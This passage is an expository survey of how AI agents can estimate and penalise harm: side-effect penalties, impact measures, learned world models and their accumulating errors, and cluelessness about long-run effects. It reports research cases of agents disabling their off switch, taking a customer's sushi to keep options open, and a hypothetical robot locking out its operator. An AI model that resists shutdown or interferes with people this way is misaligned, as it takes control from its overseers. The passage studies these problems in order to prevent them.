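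Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. Yet at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever the new option helps at least as many patients as it harms can therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones, and end up with an option that is worse than no treatment by the same test.

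The cycle arises because this test counts how many people are harmed but not how badly they are harmed. The formula of Richens, Beard and Thompson weighs harms by their size, which prevents cycles. If an agent switches only when the expected benefit is at least 1 + λ times the expected harm, every switch that risks harm must also raise expected utility, so a series of such switches can't lead back to the start. If the ranks are used as utilities, all three tuberculosis options have an expected value of 3.5, so a harm-averse doctor would stay with whichever was already standard.

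The dispute continues in recent papers such as *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026). To decide how to run the machine tomorrow, the owner needs only the probabilities and the value of each state. Counterfactuals matter mainly if he wants to know afterwards whether the operator is to blame for a stoppage, or if he thinks breaking a machine is worse than failing to save one.

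### Penalties that don't name the harm

All of these definitions assume that someone can say how good each outcome is. Methods developed in research on side effects were meant to need less information. They were based on the idea that damage usually removes options, whatever one values, so a program might avoid much of the damage by keeping options open.

The simplest penalty depends on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. This fails as soon as a task requires something irreversible, because the penalty is then already at its maximum. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it would be the same for breaking one vase or a hundred. They proposed *relative reachability*, which checks how many states the agent can still reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

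R(x; y) = the highest achievable expected value of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. With γ at 1, this is just the highest probability of ever getting there. The penalty for being in state s instead of the baseline state s′ is the average loss of reachability over all states z:

d(s; s′) = (1 / number of states) × Σ max{R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0}

The program's total reward is the reward for its task minus β times this penalty, where β sets how much side effects matter.

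A sound machine can still become worn or stopped, so all three states are reachable from it. A worn machine can never be sound again, and a stopped one stays stopped. With γ at 1 and a sound machine as the baseline, the penalty is therefore 1/3 for a worn machine and 2/3 for a stopped one. The operator then ranks the three states as the owner does, though nobody told him that wear is bad. But the penalty would be zero if the factory could repair any machine, however long and expensive the repair. Like empowerment, the measure also ignores whether the lost options matter.

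Turner and colleagues proposed *attainable utility preservation* as a more general measure. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not include the right one. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest long-run value the agent could get on the i-th of these after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

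R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the reward for its actual task. Dividing by the total attainable value keeps the penalty on a similar scale from one environment to another. Here λ is the weight of the penalty, not the harm aversion of the earlier formula.

The penalty covers increases in ability as well as decreases. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that prevents people from switching it off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty for decreases alone would not discourage that. But the penalty measures disturbance, which is only loosely related to harm, so it also applies to useful changes. A mechanic who repaired a worn machine could do much more with it, and the measure would count this as a large impact.

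Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, using random auxiliary rewards. The program passed if it avoided pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
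| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise with simulated future | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The same, next step only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| The same, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| The same, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| The same, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

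Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects in the crate test. This supports the idea that very different goals depend on many of the same options, at least in worlds this small. The comparison with relative reachability is less informative, because Turner and colleagues expected that method to also pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and penalised increases in reachability as well as decreases.

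### Why comparing the next states misses a delayed effect

The off-switch failures in the table are partly due to delay. The basic problem is easier to see in an example from Krakovna and colleagues, in which a program puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls off two steps later. Under stepwise inaction, the comparisons are:

| Step | What the program does | Actual result | Result of doing nothing at this step |
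|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | puts the vase on the belt | vase intact | vase intact |
| 2 | walks on | vase intact | vase intact |
| 3 | walks on | vase broken | vase broken |

At step 1 the vase is intact and the program could still take it off the belt, so the program has lost no options. By step 3 the vase would break even if the program did nothing, so the baseline also includes a broken vase. As a result, the damage doesn't show up in any single comparison, even though the program caused it.

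The remedy is to compare two simulated futures at step 1. An *inaction rollout* runs a model of the environment forward, assuming the agent does nothing more. If the rollout starts with the vase on the belt, the vase is broken after two more steps, but if it starts with the vase still on the floor, the vase stays intact. The agent is then penalized for this difference at step 1, when it put the vase on the belt.

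Krakovna and colleagues replace the value V of a state with a weighted average over its rollout:

RV(sₜ) = (1 − γ) × [V(sₜ) + γV(sₜ₊₁) + γ²V(sₜ₊₂) + …]

Let V be 1 while an intact vase is still possible and 0 afterwards, and let the discount factor γ be 0.9. The rollout from the floor is worth 1. On the belt, V is 1 for only two steps, so that rollout is worth 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The difference is 0.81. If the belt took fifty steps instead of two, discounting would reduce the difference to about 0.005.

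The off switch involves a subtler mistake. In a simplified version, the program will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the calculation assumes that the program will then act optimally and disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore only 1, even though the program would be shut down if it kept doing nothing. Comparing rollouts in which the program does nothing after the first step raises the penalty to about 250.

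The earlier figures for the machine also compare two rollouts, but with gentle running as the baseline instead of inaction. The operator needs the handbook to calculate these figures, just as the planning agents of Turner and colleagues needed the perfect models they were given. With a learned model, errors can build up over a long rollout.

### What followed

Two years later, some of the same researchers found a case that rollouts still don't handle (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*). An agent has to open a door to leave the house for the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalises opening the door, but the agent has to open it anyway. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore went back to a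 baseline that starts at the beginning of the task, when the door was closed and the vase was safe.

They also offered a simpler reason to preserve options, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else. Their agent earns an extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, but only tasks it could also have completed by following the baseline policy. Without that condition, the agent took the sushi away from the customer in every episode to keep tasks involving sushi possible. With that condition, an exact version of the method avoided both interference and side effects in the four environments where it could run, but it ran out of memory in a puzzle with three boxes. A neural-network approximation could handle that puzzle but caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

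All these experiments used small worlds whose state the agent could see. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes this as the main obstacle to wider use, because advanced agents work in environments that nobody can fully observe. For the machine, a penalty based on the light would miss the wear it is supposed to prevent. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) adapts attainable utility preservation to partial observation by basing it on the agent's beliefs, and makes it one of five objectives in a strict order of priority.

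*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the auxiliary values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the weight of the penalty as results come in. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but someone must identify which outcomes are undesirable.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested language-model agents for unrequested changes, and it instead studies training agents not to make them. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether language-model agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals when their instructions never mention the harm. Both papers assume which changes are bad, whereas the gridworld methods tried to avoid specifying this.

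### Counting the options left to people

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that relative reachability and attainable utility protect only the agent's own options. A robot that locked the operator out of the control room and kept the key would preserve all of its own options while leaving him with none.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, propose to count people's options directly. They worry that a system which only tries to do what people want may gradually change what they want. If gᵢ,ₜ are the goals open to a person at time t, limited to goals that promote well-being, the person's agency is

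Fₜ = Σ f(gᵢ,ₜ)

where f scores a goal by how much it would contribute to long-term well-being and whether the person can achieve it. An action a changes these scores, so the simplest evaluation of the action is the new total, Fₜ₊₁. To prevent a large gain on one goal from justifying the loss of the others, Mitelut and colleagues add weights:

K′(Fₜ, a) = Σ Uᵢ(a) × f(gᵢ,ₜ₊₁)

The weight Uᵢ is 1 if the action raises the score of goal i or leaves it unchanged, and ζᵢ if the action lowers it. Another version sums over everyone the action affects. The agent then maximises this total plus the reward for its task.

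Suppose a person has three goals with a score of 5 each, and an action would change the scores to 12, 2 and 2. The plain total rises from 15 to 16. With ζ at 0.5, the two scores that fell are halved, so the weighted total is 12 + 1 + 1 = 14 and the action counts as a loss of agency. But if the action changed the scores to 16, 0 and 0, the weighted total would be 16, and the action would count as a gain. Unless f can be negative, a lost goal has a score of zero and weighting it has no effect, even though the weights were meant to guard against such losses. Subtracting a penalty for each lost goal would avoid the problem.

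A larger difficulty is that the formula covers only one step ahead. Any long-run effects must be included in f, and Mitelut and colleagues don't specify how to calculate it. Suppose the operator's goal is to have the machine still running thirty days from now. His chance is 58.4% after a gentle first day and 47.7% after a hard one. If f reflects these chances, the formula correctly registers a loss of agency tomorrow morning, but calculating them requires everything he would need to judge the hard day without the formula. If f depends only on whether the light is on tomorrow, it gives both days the same score.

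Mitelut and colleagues acknowledge that predicting an action's effects on everyone's goals would require enormous resources. As a practical substitute, they suggest checking actions against basic principles such as human rights. Such a rule could protect people without a forecast, as a speed governor protects a machine, but someone must first anticipate the kinds of loss it should prevent.

Their simulations illustrate how options could disappear. In the first, a person chooses at random among four actions that give rewards of 1, 4, 10 and 100 with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1% respectively, so each is worth 1 on average. A learning program updates its estimate of each action's value over 10,000 choices. Across ten runs, it rated the four actions best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, whereas equal treatment would give 25% each. Estimates for actions with rare, large rewards fluctuate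 more, and the program always rates the action with the highest current estimate as best.

In the second simulation, the value that the person places on each action drifts at random. Without a program, the person kept using all four actions. Mitelut and colleagues then added a program that recommends the action the person seems to value most and raises that action's value by 1/200 of the size of the random drift. Eventually the person chose only one action. A program given only the person's original values slowed this down but didn't prevent it.

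This outcome follows from the assumed feedback, since each recommendation makes the same recommendation more likely next time. The simulation shows that a very small influence can produce this outcome if it always pushes in the same direction, but it doesn't show how often real systems have such an influence. The person ended up with more reward than without the program, so the lost options count as harm only if having a choice is valuable in itself or if the outcome is judged by the person's original values.

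When Mitelut and colleagues set a fixed limit on how far the program could shift any value, the person kept using more of the actions. They call this result trivial. The simulation did not test their formula for agency, because the limit did not require estimating f.

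## Predicting consequences by running a learned model forward

Almost every measure of harm described so far depends on a forecast. The operator could work out his forecast from the handbook. An agent without a handbook can try to learn the transition probabilities from experience, then run the learned model forward to predict where an action leads. Capable agents may contain such a model even if nobody built one in, but this section covers agents that can run their model before choosing an action.

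### The procedure

A *rollout* is one simulated run of the environment. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes how agents that can't see the full state use rollouts to plan. The present observation is only a small part of what the procedure needs:

| Step | What it needs besides the present observation |
|---|---|
| Estimate the current state | what the agent has seen and done so far, and how readings depend on the state |
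| Propose an action | a list of options, and a policy for the steps that follow |
| Sample the next state | the probabilities of each next state under that action |
| Repeat up to the horizon | a choice of horizon, and a model that stays accurate in the states it predicts |
| Score the run | a reward for each step and a discount factor |
| Compare average scores | a baseline, and enough runs to tell the options apart |

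For a machine in sound condition, a thousand simulated runs of ten days would contain about 280 stoppages after a hard first day and 127 after a gentle one, give or take ten or fifteen. That difference is large enough to rank the two actions, but sampling can miss rare events. If a hard day had one chance in a thousand of wrecking the building, a hundred runs would have a 90% chance of including no wreck, even with a perfect model.

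A mistake in the first step spoils every later step. For instance, if the operator has forgotten yesterday's hard running, he will start every run of the model from "sound", and none will include a stoppage by tomorrow.

The third step requires a model that takes the action as an input. Zhu points out that one can also train predictors on recordings that don't label the actions taken, such as ordinary video. These predictors average over the behaviour in the recordings, so they predict what usually happens next, which is of limited use to someone considering an unusual action.

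Many systems carry out only the first action of the best plan, observe the result, and plan again. Engineers call this *model predictive control*. Each new observation corrects the estimate of the state, so errors have less time to build up. Replanning helps less when the observation is as uninformative as the machine's light, and it can't undo permanent damage from the first action.

### How errors accumulate

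If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that it predicts 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the probability is about 90%.

Assuming that a model's errors are independent may overstate or understate how inaccurate its predictions become. Some errors correct themselves, as when a model predicts wear a day late and is right from then on. Others lead the model into situations its training data never covered, where it makes further errors.

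A similar result holds without assuming independence. Let e be the largest total variation distance between the true and the predicted probabilities of the next state, whatever the current state. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that after t steps the true and predicted distributions still overlap by at least

(1 − e)ᵗ

With e at 0.01, the overlap after 100 steps is at least 37%, so the predicted probability of any event at that point could be wrong by up to 63 percentage points.

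The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, turns errors in a model into errors in long-run value. They asked how accurate a model must be for its estimate of every policy's return over T steps to be within ε of the truth. Their answer was that it is enough for every transition probability and every expected reward to be within some margin α, where α is of the order of

(ε / (N T G))²

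N is the number of states and G is the largest return possible in T steps. If the return is a sum of rewards, G can grow with the horizon. Doubling the horizon can then double both T and G, which makes the permitted error sixteen times smaller. Kearns and Singh also calculated how many visits to a state are enough to estimate its probabilities that accurately. This number grows with the fourth power of N T G, so doubling both T and G multiplies it by 256. These bounds are for the worst case, and an agent may need far fewer visits.

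The version in common use today has a discount factor. If every reward is between 0 and 1 and the agent knows the rewards exactly, the lemma limits the error in the value of any policy to

γe / (1 − γ)²

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, so the error can grow with the square of the horizon. Lobel and Parr noticed that this formula counts the same mistake repeatedly, and that over long horizons it allows for more error than there is probability to get wrong. They replaced it with

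1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e))

With e at 0.01, the two limits, as a share of the highest possible value, are:

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Usual limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 9% | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 99% | 49.7% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 999% | 90.9% |

No further analysis can tighten the limit in the last column, because Lobel and Parr also give a case that reaches it exactly. To put that case in terms of the machine, suppose that one running machine in a hundred stops for good each day, but a learned model predicts that running machines run forever. The model's daily forecast is 99% accurate. Yet with a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 for each day of running, its predictions give a running machine a value of 100, when the true value is about 50. So the worst small error a model can make is to leave out a small chance of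 a permanent change, and much long-run harm consists of such changes. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that any improvement has to come from training models differently.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale with the original machine. Suppose the operator has learned every probability correctly, except that he puts the chance of wear on a gentle day at 1% instead of 2%. He estimates a 10.4% chance that the machine has stopped three days after a hard first day, close to the true 10.7%. Checking his forecasts for the week would not reveal his error, yet he expects a hard day to shorten the machine's running time by 19 days, when it shortens it by nine.

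An agent often needs only to rank its possible actions, and a model that misjudges two actions in the same direction may still rank them correctly. Lobel and Parr show that if a model's estimates of policies' values are off by at most some amount, an agent that picks the policy that looks best in the model loses at most twice that amount compared with the best policy.

### Short rollouts and a value for where they end

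One way to avoid long rollouts is to stop early and estimate the rest. The agent simulates k steps, adds up the predicted rewards, and then adds an estimate of the long-run value of the state it has reached:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ)

Suppose the operator knows that, under gentle running, a sound machine will run for another 53.3 days on average and a worn one for 3.3. He can then compare a hard day with a gentle one using a one-day rollout. A hard day leaves the machine sound with probability 0.8, so it has 0.8 × 53.3 + 0.2 × 3.3 = 43.3 days left on average. After a gentle day, it has 52.3. The difference is the same nine days found earlier, but the operator does not have to simulate the machine until it stops.

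In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) studied how many steps an agent should simulate. Their analysis accounts for both the model's ordinary inaccuracy and the error that arises when an agent improves its policy and starts visiting states that were rare in the model's training data. If the agent runs the model all the way to the horizon, the possible error grows with the square of the effective horizon. If it simulates only k steps from real states it has visited, the model's contribution to the error grows in proportion to k. Under their first formula for these short rollouts, the best choice of k was zero, which means never using the model. They then measured how well learned models coped with new policies and found that the formula was too pessimistic, especially for models trained on a lot of data. Under the revised formula, short rollouts are better than none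 when the model is accurate enough.

Model-based policy optimization uses a large number of short model rollouts as extra training data for a policy and a value estimate. In tests on simulated robots, it did as well on the four-legged Ant after 300,000 steps in the simulator as the best comparable method without a model did after 3 million.

They varied the length of the rollouts on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The best schedule started at one step and rose to 15 during training, but fixing the length at one step kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for rollouts of 200 steps, but these trained a worse policy than shorter ones. At 500 steps, the predictions were too inaccurate for the robot to learn effectively. They also replayed one real sequence of 450 steps in the model a thousand times, and the simulated runs gradually spread out until the hopping motion was hard to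 recognise.

Janner and colleagues measured how fast robots learned to move, not how well they could foresee damage. Their value estimate, V, also came from experience of the same task. Getting V right is the hard part for slow harms, because a short rollout predicts only that the machine may be worn tomorrow, and V has to account for the later effects of that wear. If V comes from a month in which no worn machine happened to stop, a one-day rollout will give the wrong answer even with a perfect model.

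Later methods vary the rollout length instead of fixing it in advance. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) estimates where the model is reliable and adapts the length to match. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) describes Imagine-then-Plan, a method for language models that chooses how far ahead to look each time.

### Language models as predictors

Language models are trained on many descriptions of what people did and what happened next, so one can prompt them to predict what an action would lead to. Early tests, such as those of Wang and colleagues with GPT-4 in 2024, mostly measured the accuracy of single predictions. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether predictions remain accurate over many steps.

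They used five text-based environments: household chores (ALFWorld), school science experiments (SciWorld), adventure games (TextWorld), a simulated online shop (WebShop) and software tools (StableToolBench). Each model read the earlier actions and responses plus the next action, and had to predict the environment's exact response. They compared general-purpose models with a small one, Qwen2.5-7B, that they trained on tens of thousands of recorded sessions in each of the first four environments and 160,000 single tool calls in the fifth.

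| Environment | Best general model, no examples | Best general model, three examples | Trained small model | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% | not tested |

The general models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better. Their scores probably understate their ability, because a prediction counted only if it matched exactly, and the same room can be described in many ways. Still, general knowledge was a poor substitute for observations of how this particular environment responds to actions.

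The last column shows *consistency* on whole tasks. Seven agents tried to complete tasks inside the trained model, and the researchers replayed the same actions in the real environment. Consistency is the success rate of these replays divided by the success rate of agents that acted in the real environment from the start. In the shop, the model was 79% accurate per step, so only about 10% of ten-step runs would be free of error if errors were independent. Replays still succeeded two thirds as often as agents that acted in the real shop from the start. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that many of the errors didn't matter to the task.

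The averages hide cases where the model wrongly predicts success, which is a serious failure for anyone predicting harm. In the adventure games, the weakest agent, GPT-4o-mini, succeeded in every game it played inside the model, but only 69% of those games succeeded when replayed in the real environment. GPT-5 used the same model, and all of its games succeeded in both. The weaker agent may have tried more unusual actions, about which the model had learned less.

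In the chores and the science experiments, Li and colleagues also gave the trained model a full description of the starting state, including what was inside closed drawers. The model was almost perfect only in these two environments. They differ from the others in other ways too, so the whole gap can't be attributed to hidden information. The high scores are evidence about prediction from a known state, but they don't show that a model could have predicted as well from what the agent saw.

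Other systems predict events on computers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven kinds of environment, including web search, programming and Android phones. The model predicts each response from the whole history of the session. In one example, an agent runs a script, and the model has to predict from the sizes of the arrays that the computer will run out of memory.

*MLE-World* (2026) describes a system that predicts the output of a machine-learning program before anyone runs it, without using the history. This works because the code, the data, the available libraries and the limits on computing time determine the result, and the system receives all of these as input. When the present observation includes everything that affects the outcome, a predictor needs only a model of how programs behave, which it learns by training on past runs.

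The training data for *MLE-World* deliberately includes failed runs. A model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where a warning would be most useful. Similarly, a factory model trained on thousands of days of records from careful operators might be poor at predicting what happens when the equipment is run hard.

Several systems use such predictions to decide whether to act. WebDreamer, a program that uses websites, describes in words what each possible click would lead to and rates the results before clicking. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, it does substantially better than programs that only react to the current page. Li and colleagues likewise report that agents did better when they checked an action in the model first, and recommend such checks for actions that can't be undone. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What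 Comes Next* (2026) contrasts these systems with another method, WM-PPO, which uses predicted consequences only during training, so the finished agent acts without predicting anything.

A check of this kind can be highly accurate and still work poorly when harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in a thousand does serious damage, and the check correctly classifies 99% of harmful actions and 99% of harmless ones. About 1.1% of all actions will fail the check, but only one in eleven of those would have done serious damage, so users may soon start to override it. A check that approved everything would be 99.9% accurate but would catch no harmful actions. Judging such a system therefore requires its accuracy on harmful actions alone, which an average over ordinary steps doesn't provide.

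### Systems that magnify small errors

More data and better training can reduce all of these errors. They do much less about *chaos*, in which small differences between two states grow exponentially. If a sensor's error is δ and errors grow at rate λ, the error after time t is about δ × exp(λt). Forecasts remain useful until it reaches the largest tolerable error, Δ, which happens at about

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ / δ)

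The sensor's precision appears only inside the logarithm, so making the sensor ten times more precise adds the same amount of time, 2.3/λ, however precise it already was.

One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 at every step and drops the whole-number part. The rule is known exactly and involves no chance, but each step doubles any error. If the starting number is measured to within 0.001 and the forecast can be off by up to 0.1, forecasts are useful for between six and seven steps. A sensor ten times more accurate extends this to about ten steps, and one a million times more accurate extends it to fewer than 27.

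Weather is the best-known case. If errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring ten times more accurately extends the forecast by about 6.6 days. The real gain is probably smaller. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors double much faster in small features, such as individual clouds, than in large ones, such as storm systems. If so, measuring ever smaller features would extend the forecast by less and less, up to a finite limit. Meteorologists usually put that limit at about two weeks for forecasts of the weather on a particular day.

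Machine-learning models have reopened the question of how far ahead the weather can be predicted, because they run fast enough for experiments that used to require too much computing. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, to search for the starting conditions that would have made its forecasts for 2020 most accurate. Using those conditions reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

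They used the later weather to find the starting conditions, so the result doesn't mean anyone can now forecast a month ahead. Some of the improvement also came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. The same starting conditions reduced a different model's error by at most 21%. There is also reason to distrust machine-learning models like GraphCast on how far ahead weather can be predicted. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, gave a machine-learning model two almost identical starting points. The tiny difference didn't grow as fast as physical theory and conventional models predict, so its forecasts would wrongly imply that weather is predictable without limit. When the initial difference was as large as the errors in today's measurements, the model behaved much more realistically. The two-week figure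 may be too low, but a model that underestimates the growth of small errors can't establish that.

Chaos limits predictions of particular events more than predictions of averages. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. An agent whose action shifts the averages can still assess that effect. The machine's future is uncertain because wear happens by chance, not because of chaos. An operator who already sees the machine's state and knows the probabilities exactly gains nothing from measuring that state more finely.

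### Effects for which the model has no variable

Suppose that running the machine hard also shakes the floor and slowly cracks the foundations of the building next door. A model whose only states are "sound", "worn" and "stopped" can't represent this damage. Ten more years of records on wear would make its forecasts more precise, but its rollouts would still leave out the cracks.

In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) analyse agents that choose actions using an incomplete causal model. They start from a well-known story about a city in colonial India, where a governor paid a bounty for dead cobras. People bred cobras for the money, some of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more cobras than before.

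In their version, the snake population is 0, 1 or 2. Each unit costs the governor 2, and paying the bounty costs 1. Without a bounty the population is 1, for a total of −2. The governor expects the bounty to reduce it to 0, for a total of −1, so he introduces it. But his model leaves out breeding, which raises the population to 2, for a total of −5. He reasoned correctly from what he believed, and simulating the policy more often or further ahead wouldn't have helped.

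The governor at least learns that his model is wrong, because it ruled out this result. He has to look for another model, and he withdraws the bounty. Halpern and colleagues contrast him with an imaginary tribe whose members pray every morning before dawn because they believe that the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as their model predicts. They could discover their mistake only by skipping the prayer, which they think would be a disaster. Halpern and colleagues call this a *steady state*, in which the action is the best one given the agent's beliefs and its results never give the agent a reason to change them.

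A wrong model can also keep an agent from ever settling on an action. In another of their examples, an agent is sure that one of two actions succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both succeed 50% of the time. After using the first action for a while, she sees that it works only half the time, concludes that the second must be the better one, and switches. The same thing then happens with the second. She keeps switching forever because no single result rules out either of her theories.

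One can tell an agent that its model is probably incomplete. Halpern and colleagues formalise this by giving each action a a probability ξ(a) of producing something the agent couldn't have foreseen, and giving such a discovery a value v\*. The value of the action is then

ξ(a) × v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (its value according to the known models)

This can make an agent more willing to explore, or more cautious if v\* is low. The agent might estimate ξ from how often similar actions have surprised it before. But v\* is much harder to set, since the agent would have to know how good or bad the surprises are.

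Feedback can correct for a missing variable only after the effect appears in something the agent observes. That may be soon enough for a bounty, but it is too late for the building next door if the first effect the agent observes is its collapse.

### Cluelessness

If an action's effects spread for centuries, nearly all of them may be impossible to foresee. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman used this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Small acts can also change which people are born by changing when couples meet, and those people's acts change who is born after them. Because the foreseeable effects are a tiny fraction of the total, Lenman concluded that we have hardly any idea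 which actions are right by the consequentialist standard.

The obvious reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. Sparing the woman might have led to a tyrant, but killing her might have prevented the birth of someone who would have stopped a tyrant. If the two are equally likely, they add nothing to the expected value, so only the foreseeable effects count. For example, an action that does 10 units of foreseeable good, and is equally likely to do a million units of unforeseeable good or harm, has an expected value of 10.

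Lenman doubted that ignorance entitles anyone to treat the possibilities as equally likely. He also thought the foreseeable effects would be a very weak reason for choosing, like picking one plan for the D-Day landings over another because it spares a dog a broken leg. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because if the dog's leg is the only known difference between the plans, it is still a reason to prefer one of them, however small it is beside what is at stake.

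Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), argued that the cancelling reply works when there is no more reason to expect a good surprise from one action than from the other, but fails in some other cases. For example, helping someone across the road delays traffic and so changes who is eventually born, but nobody has reason to think the new people will be better or worse than those they replace. Greaves called this *simple* cluelessness and thought it harmless.

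*Complex* cluelessness arises when there are reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Giving money to prevent malaria saves children's lives, but it may also affect population growth, economic development and local politics, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether each of these changes would be for the better. The effects have no symmetry that would make them cancel, and a slight imbalance is enough to outweigh everything else. If an action has a direct benefit of 10 units, a 50.1% chance of a million units of later good and a 49.9% chance of equal harm, the later effects add 2,000 units in expectation. Someone who can say only that the chance of good is between 49.9% and 50.1% can't narrow the action's expected value beyond a range of −1,990 to +2,010 units.

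One response is to pick the most plausible probability anyway and act on it. This always gives an answer, but a slightly different and equally defensible guess would often reverse it. Another is to use the whole range of probabilities, but then many pairs of actions can't be ranked. Some people prefer actions that keep options open, so that better-informed people can decide later. That seems sensible for a machine or a vase, but over centuries it assumes that later people will use their options well, which is one of the disputed questions.

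Missing variables make the problem harder, because the decisive effect may be one that nobody has thought of. Greaves and William MacAskill have argued that this difficulty is not unusual, since every model is coarse and an agent can only do what is reasonable given the possibilities it knows about, perhaps adding a catch-all possibility for the rest. But someone then has to put a value on the catch-all, which is the same problem as choosing v\*. The bad surprises that have followed many new technologies suggest a negative value, but people may notice the dangers of acting more readily than the dangers of doing nothing, which would suggest a higher one.

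A more modest reply is that many effects die out. The hard day's effect on the chance of a stoppage, for example, had mostly faded after about three months. Where effects fade like this, an agent can ignore the distant future without knowing anything about it. Lenman's argument depends on effects that don't fade, such as who is born, and on counting them all. The owner who cares only about this machine's earnings isn't clueless about a hard day, since the consequences he can't foresee don't matter to him. Whether the hard day was good or bad for everyone, forever, is a much more difficult question, and no learned model is likely to answer it.

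## Learning long-run value from experience

An agent that has often seen what follows a given state can store the average result as a number. The next time it is in that state, it can look up the number instead of simulating the future. The lookup needs only the present state because the number already summarizes what followed in the past. Experienced chess players do something similar when they see at a glance that a position is lost.

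### What a sound machine is worth

The stored number is the long-run value V(s), and researchers call the recursion that defines it the *Bellman equation*. To compare actions, the agent needs the value of taking action a now and following its usual policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

Suppose a running machine earns 2 on a hard day and 1 on a gentle day, and a stopped one earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.95, and the operator will run the machine gently from tomorrow on. A worn machine earns 1 today and has a 0.7 chance of still running tomorrow, so

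V(worn) = 1 + 0.95 × 0.7 × V(worn)

which gives about 3.0. For a sound machine,

V(sound) = 1 + 0.95 × [0.98 × V(sound) + 0.02 × V(worn)]

which gives about 15.3. If the first day is hard instead, the value is 2 + 0.95 × (0.8 × 15.3 + 0.2 × 3.0), or 14.2. The hard day earns 1 more at once but costs 2.1 later. An operator who has these numbers can see that gentle running is better without simulating a single stoppage.

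The ranking depends on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Worn | Sound, gentle first day | Sound, hard first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| 0.90 | 2.7 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.95 | 3.0 | 15.3 | 14.2 |
| 0.99 | 3.3 | 35.7 | 30.9 |

The two actions have equal value at a discount factor just below 0.90. An operator who looks up stored values accepts the discount factor used to compute them, even if he doesn't know it.

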